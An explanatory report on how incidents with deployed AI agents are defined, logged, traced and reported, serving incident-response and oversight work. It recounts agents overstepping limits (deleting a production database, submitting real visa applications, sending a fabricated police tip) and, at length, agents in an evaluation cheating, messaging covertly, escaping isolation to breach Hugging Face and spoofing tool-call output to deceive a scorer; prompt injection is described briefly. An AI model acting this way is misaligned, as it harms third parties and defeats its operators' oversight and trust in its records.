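# Recording incidents with deployed AI agents: logs, reports, severity codes and the reliability of observers

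## What an agent incident is and how it becomes a record

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent acts directly, sometimes over hundreds of steps with nobody watching. An agent typically consists of a language model and scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes the model's output to the tools and brings the results back. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish.

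Unlike a chatbot, an agent can do damage through its own actions, even when its answer is correct. If an office manager asks what forty desk chairs would cost, a chatbot might give her a wrong price, which does no damage until somebody relies on it. An agent might open a supplier's site, fill in the order form to reach the page with the total, and submit the form on the company's account. It then gives her the correct price, but the company now owes money for chairs that nobody wanted.

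IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission that let the agent run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

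Broadly, an agent incident is an event in which an AI agent causes harm or crosses a limit that its operator has set. The OECD's definition covers the harm, and recent US federal guidance covers the limit. What people later know about an incident depends on who noticed it, which records survived, who reported it and how they classified it.

### Harm, hazard and near miss

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the harm-based definition for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

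- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so ordering the unwanted chairs is an incident if the company has to pay for them. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms. Perset and Aranda classify near misses, events that could have become incidents, as hazards. The chair order is therefore a hazard if the supplier cancels it within the hour at no charge. The EU's AI Act uses a similar list of more severe harms to define the "serious incident" that companies must report.

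Outsiders can apply this kind of definition without access to the agent because they can see injuries and invoices. But luck then affects the classification. Whether the chair order counts as an incident depends on the supplier's cancellation policy, which is unrelated to how the agent behaved.

### The control incident

In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They were the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed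 actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures in question are those that define the scope of the task or secure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. (The full term is "SI control incident". An executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

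This definition does not require an incident to cause harm or affect anyone outside the operator's organisation. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so the chair order would arguably qualify even if it were fully refunded. The manager never told the agent not to buy anything, but asking for a price implied that it shouldn't. The word "significant" leaves room for judgement, and an order for forty chairs probably qualifies, though one for a box of pens might not.

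A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The order would plausibly count as a control near-miss if the company's account required a second person's approval and the order stalled there. The OECD instead calls an event a near miss when the harm does not occur, even if the agent went well past its limits. A refunded order can therefore be a near miss under the OECD's definition and a full incident under the agencies' definition, so adding up figures from both kinds of scheme mixes the two.

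The agencies also separate the control incident from the older cybersecurity incident, which US law defines, roughly, as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the target of a cybersecurity incident is a system or its information. Earlier official thinking had treated the AI system as a target. SecurityWeek reported on a CISA exercise about incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems and information connected with it.

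A case from 2026 shows why the older category was too narrow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model had plainly gone outside its task, although nobody had attacked it and it had not broken into any system. The categories can also overlap, since an agent that breaks into another company's system without instruction causes both kinds of incident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a similar division in its general incident-response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity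 incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### Why prompt injection falls outside

Under the federal guidance, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them, such as on a web page or in an email. If the chair supplier's page had contained a hidden instruction for visiting agents to complete a purchase, the agencies would treat the order as instructed. They also treat actions as instructed when they result from a backdoored model, one that somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave.

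The National Law Review sums up the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Hoefer defends this test on the grounds that someone is trying to make the system misbehave in a jailbreak or an injection, while nobody told it to do what it did in a control incident. The remedies also differ. An operator can counter injection by filtering what the agent reads or blocking malicious sites. When there is no attacker, the operator has to examine the agent's permissions, its instructions and, if the operator is also the developer, its training.

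In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations harmed. The exclusion suits a document about agents that escape their operators' control, but his criticism is fair when it comes to record-keeping. A company that opened a file only when an event met the definition would have no record of an agent that emptied an account after a prompt injection. The OECD's definition would cover that case, because Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as a form of use.

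A more awkward problem is that somebody has to apply the test before anybody knows why the agent acted. When the invoice arrives, the office manager knows that the agent ordered forty chairs, but not whether hidden text directed it, whether it misread her request, or whether it submitted the form because no other page showed a total. Outsiders know even less. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, which would help explain how an injection succeeded. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, finds that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately address "unobservable decision rationales", and warns that responders may therefore fail to grasp the scope of an incident. Running the task again may not reveal the cause either. Participants in a NIST workshop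 noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The objection weakens the exclusion but does not defeat it. The agencies ask whether anyone directed the action, which is a narrower question than what the agent was trying to do. Injected text can affect an agent only if the agent reads it, so a complete transcript (the readable record of a run, with its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs) should contain the text. But finding the text does not prove that it caused the action, and a backdoor may leave nothing in the transcript that looks like an instruction. It seems safer to record at once what the agent did and which limit it crossed, and to enter the cause as provisional. A scheme that opens a file only after investigators establish that an action was uninstructed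 will miss every case whose cause stays unknown.

### From event to count

An agent's action goes through several steps before it is counted in a table of incidents, and cases or details can be lost at each step.

An observer or a monitor must first detect the incident. An observer is a person who sees the agent's actions, their effects or a transcript, and may judge that something is wrong. A monitor is software, often itself a language model, that makes the same judgement. Many events probably go undetected. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture unauthorised agent actions. Even a developer with strong reason to look can be slow to detect an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company took 72 days to detect it, according to the TechRadar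 article.

Delay then reduces the time left to save the logs, the records that software makes automatically while an agent works. The agent's own software keeps some of them, and the systems it acts on keep others. The Mitiga co-founder gives 90 days as a typical retention period. He writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents had breached a government system there, which would leave an organisation with that retention period six days to save its oldest relevant entries. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, and by then logs of the breaches kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

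Next, somebody has to report the incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "report" in the strict sense of a formal notification to a designated government body, as opposed to the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a framework covering seven features of a reporting system, including who submits and receives reports, how far a risk must have materialised, and whether reporters stay anonymous. A system that accepts only reports of materialised harm leaves out near misses. People may also hold back information because, as Hoefer observes, a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew of it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

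A coder, who may be a person or a model, then assigns the report a category, which leaves out much of the detail. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data or the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). They acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart. One coder might attribute the chair order to a vague request, which is a contextual factor, and another to standing instructions that didn't mention purchases, which is a system factor. Ezell and colleagues accept this because they want analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix. That is reasonable for an investigation, but it causes problems for statistics, because two coders who understand an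 event identically can still categorize it differently.

Severity is defined even more loosely. Perset and Aranda call the seriousness of an incident "highly context-dependent" and leave each jurisdiction free to define it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to establish severity scoring, but list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, then, two companies may well score the same event differently.

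The last step is counting, which requires a rule for what counts as one incident. The 20 visa applications could be counted as one incident or as 20, and the OECD's phrase "series of events" permits counting them as one. The TechRadar article notes that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation. Its author's own tally of lab reports and documented instances is "most likely over 80", but he does not publish his counting rule. Some of the gap could therefore come from events that the companies' accounts left out, and some from splitting a single account into several incidents.

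### Noticing, agreeing and being right

Incident data can be unreliable because people fail to notice incidents or because those who classify them disagree. For example, a company's agents might place 100 unauthorised orders in a year, of which staff notice 20. If two coders working independently put all 20 in the same categories, the coding is consistent, but the data still omit 80 orders. At a second company, staff might notice all 100 unauthorised orders, but the coders differ on 40, so the list is complete but the breakdown by category is unreliable. Better monitoring would help the first company but not the second, which needs clearer category definitions.

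Noticed cases are also unlikely to be a representative sample. An unwanted purchase is easier to notice than an agent reading a file outside its task, because the purchase produces an invoice. If conspicuous incidents are also easier to classify, coders will agree more often on the noticed cases than they would on the full set.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters reach the same judgement. Researchers often express it as kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Neither measures whether the judgement matches what happened. Suppose two coders both work from the agent's closing summary of the chair task, which gives the price but omits the order. Both enter "no incident". They agree completely, but both are wrong, because the order appears in the supplier's order book.

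Disagreement between two coders is more informative about their accuracy than agreement. If a case has one correct code and the coders differ, at least one of them is wrong. If they differ on 30 cases out of 100, they have made at least 30 errors in 200 codings, so their average accuracy is at most 85 per cent. If they agree on every case, their accuracy could still be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

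Measuring accuracy requires comparing the codes with independent evidence, such as the logs of the system on which the agent acted. Agreement among similar raters is a poor substitute, because they may share blind spots. This is a good reason for one of the federal practices summarized in the National Law Review, in which humans verify key facts and models from outside the originating model's family cross-check them. For some codes, such as severity, no independent evidence exists. A supplier's database can show whether the agent ordered forty unwanted chairs, but not how severe the incident was. A severity code can only be right or wrong relative to a written scale.

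## What agent logs must capture and how far they can be trusted

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a complete activity log, with every input and output of the language model and of the scaffolding, including any filters that screen web pages. Investigators need these records to find out why an agent acted as it did. If an agent mistakenly ordered forty chairs, for example, the invoice would show what it bought, and a log of the model alone would show that it produced the order, but neither would show whether somebody had switched off the filter that should have stopped it.

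### One run, field by field

The agent in the chair run starts with a system prompt, which gives the standing instructions for every task, and a user prompt, in which the manager asks for a price. It then reasons in writing, opens the supplier's site, reads the page, and fills in and submits the form. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of information to the causes it can help identify: system factors, contextual factors or cognitive errors. The table below applies their scheme to this run.

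| What the log holds | Question about the chair order | Causes it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Did the standing instructions mention purchases? | System |
| User prompt | What exactly did the manager ask for? | Contextual |
| Outside information, such as page text | Did the page contain hidden instructions or a confusing form? | Contextual |
| Written reasoning | What did the agent write about the order before placing it? | All three |
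| Responses and actions, including tool calls | What did the agent submit, and what did it tell the manager? | All three |
| Scaffolding logs, including filters and refusals | Did a safeguard block the order, pass it or never see it? | System |
| Timestamps and identifiers | Which agent acted, when, and for which user? | All three |
| Model version and settings | Can an investigator run the task again under the same conditions? | All three |
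| State of the tool | What was in the shopping cart before and after? | Contextual |

The arguments of a tool call, the exact values the agent passes to the tool, matter more than the name of the call. An entry that reads "submit form" could describe an enquiry or an order, whereas the arguments would show a quantity of 40, a delivery address and a payment account. The tool's output matters too, because if the supplier's site returned an order number, the agent had evidence of a purchase and still left it out of its summary.

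A log of completed actions alone leaves out failed attempts, which can help explain an incident. If the company's software rejected the form twice before accepting a third version, the agent seems more likely to have been working around a rule than to have been careless. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to log the actions an agent attempted as well as those it completed, along with any error codes. Their list has no separate item for human approvals, which seems a gap. When a person clicks "allow", the log should record who clicked, when, and what text was on the screen, because someone who let the agent continue on the supplier's site may not have meant to let it buy chairs.

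Some relevant facts never enter the activity log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Similarly, the manager may have saved the company's card in her browser months before the chair task. Only she can supply that information, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for such details.

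Investigators need version numbers to repeat a run faithfully, because they must use the same model, scaffolding and settings. The settings include the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. A developer may also have changed the model between the order and the invoice, so Ezell and colleagues want a change log for each new version. Without one, an investigator could test the current agent, see it behave well and wrongly conclude that the manager's request was at fault.

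### Linking the steps into a trace

A chronological log is enough when one agent works alone. When several agents are working, an investigator also needs to know which task each step belonged to. Engineers record this in a trace, which is a set of linked records called spans, each covering one operation. Each span contains the trace's identifier, its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent span, which covers the operation that started it.

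OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is adapting this method to agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers calls to the model itself. A simplified trace of the chair run might look like this:

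| Span | Operation | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Invoke the purchasing agent | None |
| B | Call the model | A |
| C | Execute a tool: open the supplier's page | A |
| D | Call the model | A |
| E | Execute a tool: submit the form | A |

An investigator can start from the order in span E and follow the parent link to span A to find the manager's request. The links show only the structure of the run, so the investigator has to read the model's output in span D to learn why the agent submitted the form.

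Traces often break when an agent hands a task to a subagent. Suppose the purchasing agent hands the form to a second agent that specialises in forms. If the software passes on the trace and parent span identifiers with the task, the second agent's spans appear beneath the first agent's. If it passes on only the text of the task, the second agent's software starts a new trace with no parent, and the order looks like a purchase that nobody requested. The risk is greatest when a task passes from one company's software to another's.

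TrueFoundry, a software vendor, notes that the conventions now cover passing such identifiers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. According to its documentation, Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires a shared conversation identifier on every span and a unique name for each agent in a multi-agent workflow. A shared identifier lets an investigator gather both agents' records, but it doesn't show which agent delegated the order.

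The format is still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the conventions for generative AI had "Development" status in May 2026. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, and version 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. A company that searches a year of logs for one field name could therefore miss some records, so it should store the convention's version with each log.

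Records kept outside the trace may not show which agent acted. The supplier's server records the account that placed the order, and if five agents share the company's account, their entries look identical. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop on incident management called for stronger control over the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. If each agent had its own credentials, investigators could tell the agents apart in the supplier's records even when the trace has broken.

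### Detecting changes to a log

An agent with wide permissions may be able to edit its own log, and so may an employee who would rather nobody read it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, written H below, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a different fingerprint, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

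- h1 = H(entry 1: "opened the order form")
- h2 = H(h1 and entry 2: "submitted an order for 40 chairs")
- h3 = H(h2 and entry 3: "reported the price to the manager")

Suppose the three fingerprints are 3a7, c19 and 5e2 (real ones are much longer), and the company sends the last one to its auditor. Somebody later changes entry 2 to "closed the order form". Recalculating the chain then gives 80d for the second fingerprint. Because the third depends on the second, it also changes, to f44, and no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting or moving entry 2 would also cause a mismatch.

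The auditor's copy is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving the chain internally consistent. The copy protects only the entries made before the company sent it, so a company that sends a fingerprint every hour leaves up to an hour of entries open to undetected changes.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the software wrote nothing when the agent submitted the order form, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. A chain also does not show that an entry was true. If the software recorded "closed the order form" when the agent placed the order, the chain would preserve that false entry. To find omissions and false entries, an investigator needs a second record from a different source.

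### Records kept by the system acted on

The second record of the chair order is the supplier's server log, which contains the time, the account and the contents of the order. The purchasing agent probably can't alter this log, so it would reveal an order missing from the agent's own log. It would not show the manager's request, the agent's reasoning or any attempts that the company's software blocked, because none of these reached the supplier.

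The agent's side of the record is often harder for outsiders to obtain. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing a prompt injection. Public advisories describe what happened, but to establish how and why the agent complied, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may each control part of the evidence, and that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide that evidence.

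Combining two logs also requires something that appears in both, such as an order number, a credential or a network address. Timestamps help if both systems use the same time zone and their clocks agree.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 severely tested these methods. OpenAI was evaluating agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

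Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. From these the company could reconstruct a timeline, identify the stolen credentials and conclude that autonomous agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model they ran on. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by the company that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The figure is a minimum because it includes only the actions the company could recover.

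OpenAI had relevant records weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". Better logs would not have helped much here, because the responders had already found the message board.

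OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. The connection emerged on 20 July, after a further alert. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files on an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company's logs were enough on their own to identify the incident, so the two companies had to compare details that appeared in both sets.

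#### What the transcripts added

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

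A conventional trace would have shown little of this cooperation. OpenAI had launched the agents as separate runs, so no parent link connected an agent that assigned work to the agent that did it. The researchers had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

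The agents were also hard to identify, because they chose their own names on the board. The researchers at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The package store's records could not easily have settled such questions, because OpenAI had originally given many runs the same credential for the store.

OpenAI found a clue to the cause by linking the board to the evaluation results. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks pushed agents towards the board, and reasoning in the transcripts supports that explanation.

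The transcripts recorded approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that the company retrieved. For three main events, the two published accounts compare as follows, in Coordinated Universal Time:

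| Event | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials, 10 July | 09:41; 14 credentials | About 09:40; two credentials |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | 04:38 | About 04:40 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 16:07 | About 16:00 |

The times in the two accounts agree to within minutes, but the accounts are not fully independent. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but they relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. Despite abundant logs, the two counts of credentials differ by a factor of seven, and neither account explains why.

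#### What was missing or false

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some of these gaps occurred because resetting an agent's container, the sealed environment it worked in, erased recent history. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended early.

The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good way to test one log against another, though with a sample of 100 the sampling error is roughly six percentage points either way. It also can't detect activity that left no message. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that touched the main board, so the search could have missed an agent that worked entirely elsewhere.

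By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control over the machines that hosted it, so they may have been able to alter the record. The researchers saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they think significant changes are unlikely. If a fingerprint of the board had been stored elsewhere every hour, they could have checked whether entries made before each fingerprint were later changed.

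A fingerprint would not have caught the spoofed tool calls. Agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the search missed at least one known case, and they acknowledge that a more skilful spoof might leave no trace.

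OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements might be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent rewrote a stored log afterwards. That distinction is of little help to an investigator who relies on a transcript, because the false output was already there when the software saved it. The outside researchers' evidence is more persuasive on this point because they identify specific transcripts in which the command and the output do not match.

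The researchers also don't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They couldn't question or rerun the model chiefly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible safety measure, but it removed the model access that Ezell and colleagues recommend for reconstructing an incident.

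### Written reasoning as testimony

An agent's written reasoning can include a stated purpose, which the other fields lack. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in writing to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. They also cite research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that models penalised for writing about cheating may learn to hide it. It seems best to treat the reasoning as a witness statement, which may be mistaken or misleading even when detailed.

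The Hugging Face transcripts contain plain mistakes. Agents wrote at length about how the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agent that started the main message board thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently unaware that they were responding to its own message. Although false, both statements are useful evidence of what the agents were acting on.

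Motive is harder to check. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The researchers had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The labellers found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100, and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. They judged the scorer to be the primary motive in about 60 per cent of cases, and solutions or other agents' work in about 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate.

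The agents' actions support the researchers' reading. Before the attack, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. They therefore had little need for a stolen answer, but they still believed they had to make the answer look legitimate. Some had also set up programs to send back information about the scorer after their own runs ended. Actions like these are stronger evidence than many similar statements from copies of one model.

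The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but they seem to have been unusually candid in their reasoning. The deception they described targeted the automated scorer. An investigator can't count on the same candour from an agent that expects a monitor to read its reasoning.

### Retention, privacy and cost

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stores inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers similarly keep complete agent logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. But logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted well before Anthropic detected the false police tip.

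The paper partly answers this by proposing that logs be kept longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default, so a full investigation of their incidents may be impossible from the start.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. These duties would probably not cover an agent that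 orders office furniture. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, reached the formal draft stage in 2025.

The longer logs are stored, the more harm a leak could do. An agent's log may contain private messages, customer records and passwords, so Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller versions to investigators who need them. Analysis can also expose the data. Hugging Face first tried to examine its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

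Reading logs can cost far more than most organisations could spend on an incident. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, and it took some time for anybody to notice that one agent had overlooked a large amount of data. More detail can also make a log harder to use. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped favouring a separate event for each message because long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to search and connect them.

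Official guidance on these choices is at an early stage. NIST's Internal Report 8621, which summarises its workshop, sets out plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that this work could lead to an update of SP 800-92, the agency's guide to log management, and that the update would cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. Workshop participants said that preserving prompts and tool records for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has set no deadline for the guidance.

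## What a structured incident report contains

Most people who study an incident never see its logs. They rely on a report containing the facts its writer thought were important. If a free-form report doesn't mention something, it is hard to tell whether it didn't happen, the writer didn't know about it, or the writer didn't think to include it.

Press accounts of the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police differ in which facts they include. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* gives much of the tip's wording, but omits the exact day Anthropic discovered the tip and the fact that it was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* includes both facts. A researcher who had only the Business Times article couldn't tell whether the tip had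 reached a detective.

A structured report asks every reporter the same questions. It can offer "unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld" as separate answers, so readers can tell why information is missing. Researchers can also sort a thousand completed forms by a field such as the agent's permissions, but they would have to read and interpret narrative reports one by one. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect data on accidents and near misses through formal systems of this kind, and use the data to review single cases and find patterns across many.

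The form takes time to fill in, and the reporter may not know everything it requires. The office manager whose agent bought forty chairs can supply the invoice and her own request, but not the model's version or its random seed. If those fields were compulsory, she would have to guess or give up. Ezell and colleagues expect reports from many kinds of people, including users, outside testers and companies that build on somebody else's model, and they suggest that developers add the details that only developers have. OpenAI already lets users include a conversation ID when they send feedback, and the company can use it to find the matching logs. The manager would then copy the ID instead of answering a dozen technical questions.

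Disclosure is the greater risk for a company, because a prompt may contain a customer's personal data and scaffolding code may be a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues would therefore add only the less sensitive details to the redacted log: the exact model and system version, any harmless settings, and a basic description of each tool. The developer would keep everything else, including the history of changes, until an investigator asked for it. This division is sensible, but it lets the developer decide what outsiders see first, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

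A fixed form can also miss what its designers didn't foresee, so it still needs a box for a narrative and an "other" option whose entries someone reviews.

### What existing schemes leave out

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both draw on news articles. According to Ezell and colleagues, both mostly hold high-level information that helps identify trends. The AI Incident Database classifies incidents by sector, risk domain, type of harm and stage of the system's life. Someone could classify the chair order as a financial loss during deployment, but readers wouldn't learn that the agent had access to a payment account.

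Aviation has a more developed scheme for causes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Its four levels run from the organisation down to the person at the controls: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. The chair order would fit this scheme well. The company may have adopted agents in a hurry (organisation), given this one blanket permission to buy (supervision) and sent it to a site with a confusing form (precondition), where it pressed the wrong button (act).

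The table compares these schemes on five items that matter for agents. HFACS classifies causes and is not a complete report form, so its column shows the HFACS level closest to each item.

| Item | AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | HFACS | Report proposed by Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Not recorded systematically | Partly, under preconditions | Name, version and possible actions |
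| Permissions | Not recorded systematically | Partly, under supervision | Logins, keys and other access requirements |
| Instructions | Not recorded systematically | Partly, under supervision | Prompts, redacted where necessary |
| Limit crossed | Only if a news story mentions it | Partly, under unsafe acts | No separate item |
| Means of detection | Only if a news story mentions it | Missing | No separate item |

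Even the scheme that Ezell and colleagues designed for agents does not cover the last two rows. They start from the OECD's definition of an incident, which depends on harm, so they have less need to ask which limit the agent crossed. Under the US federal definition of a control incident, a coder needs to know that limit first. An investigator can often work it out from the instructions if the report includes them.

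How an incident was detected is harder to recover later, because the agent's own log doesn't show what led a person to look at it. This matters when comparing totals, because a company that finds incidents with a monitor and one that waits for complaints report different kinds of event.

### Coding the cause

Broad categories can hide the difference between two failures. Ezell and colleagues take an example from Paeth and colleagues, who compare two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle. Another vehicle's unexpected braking triggered one, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A coarse scheme could record both as collisions with physical injury and the same technical cause, although an engineer would have to fix a different problem in each.

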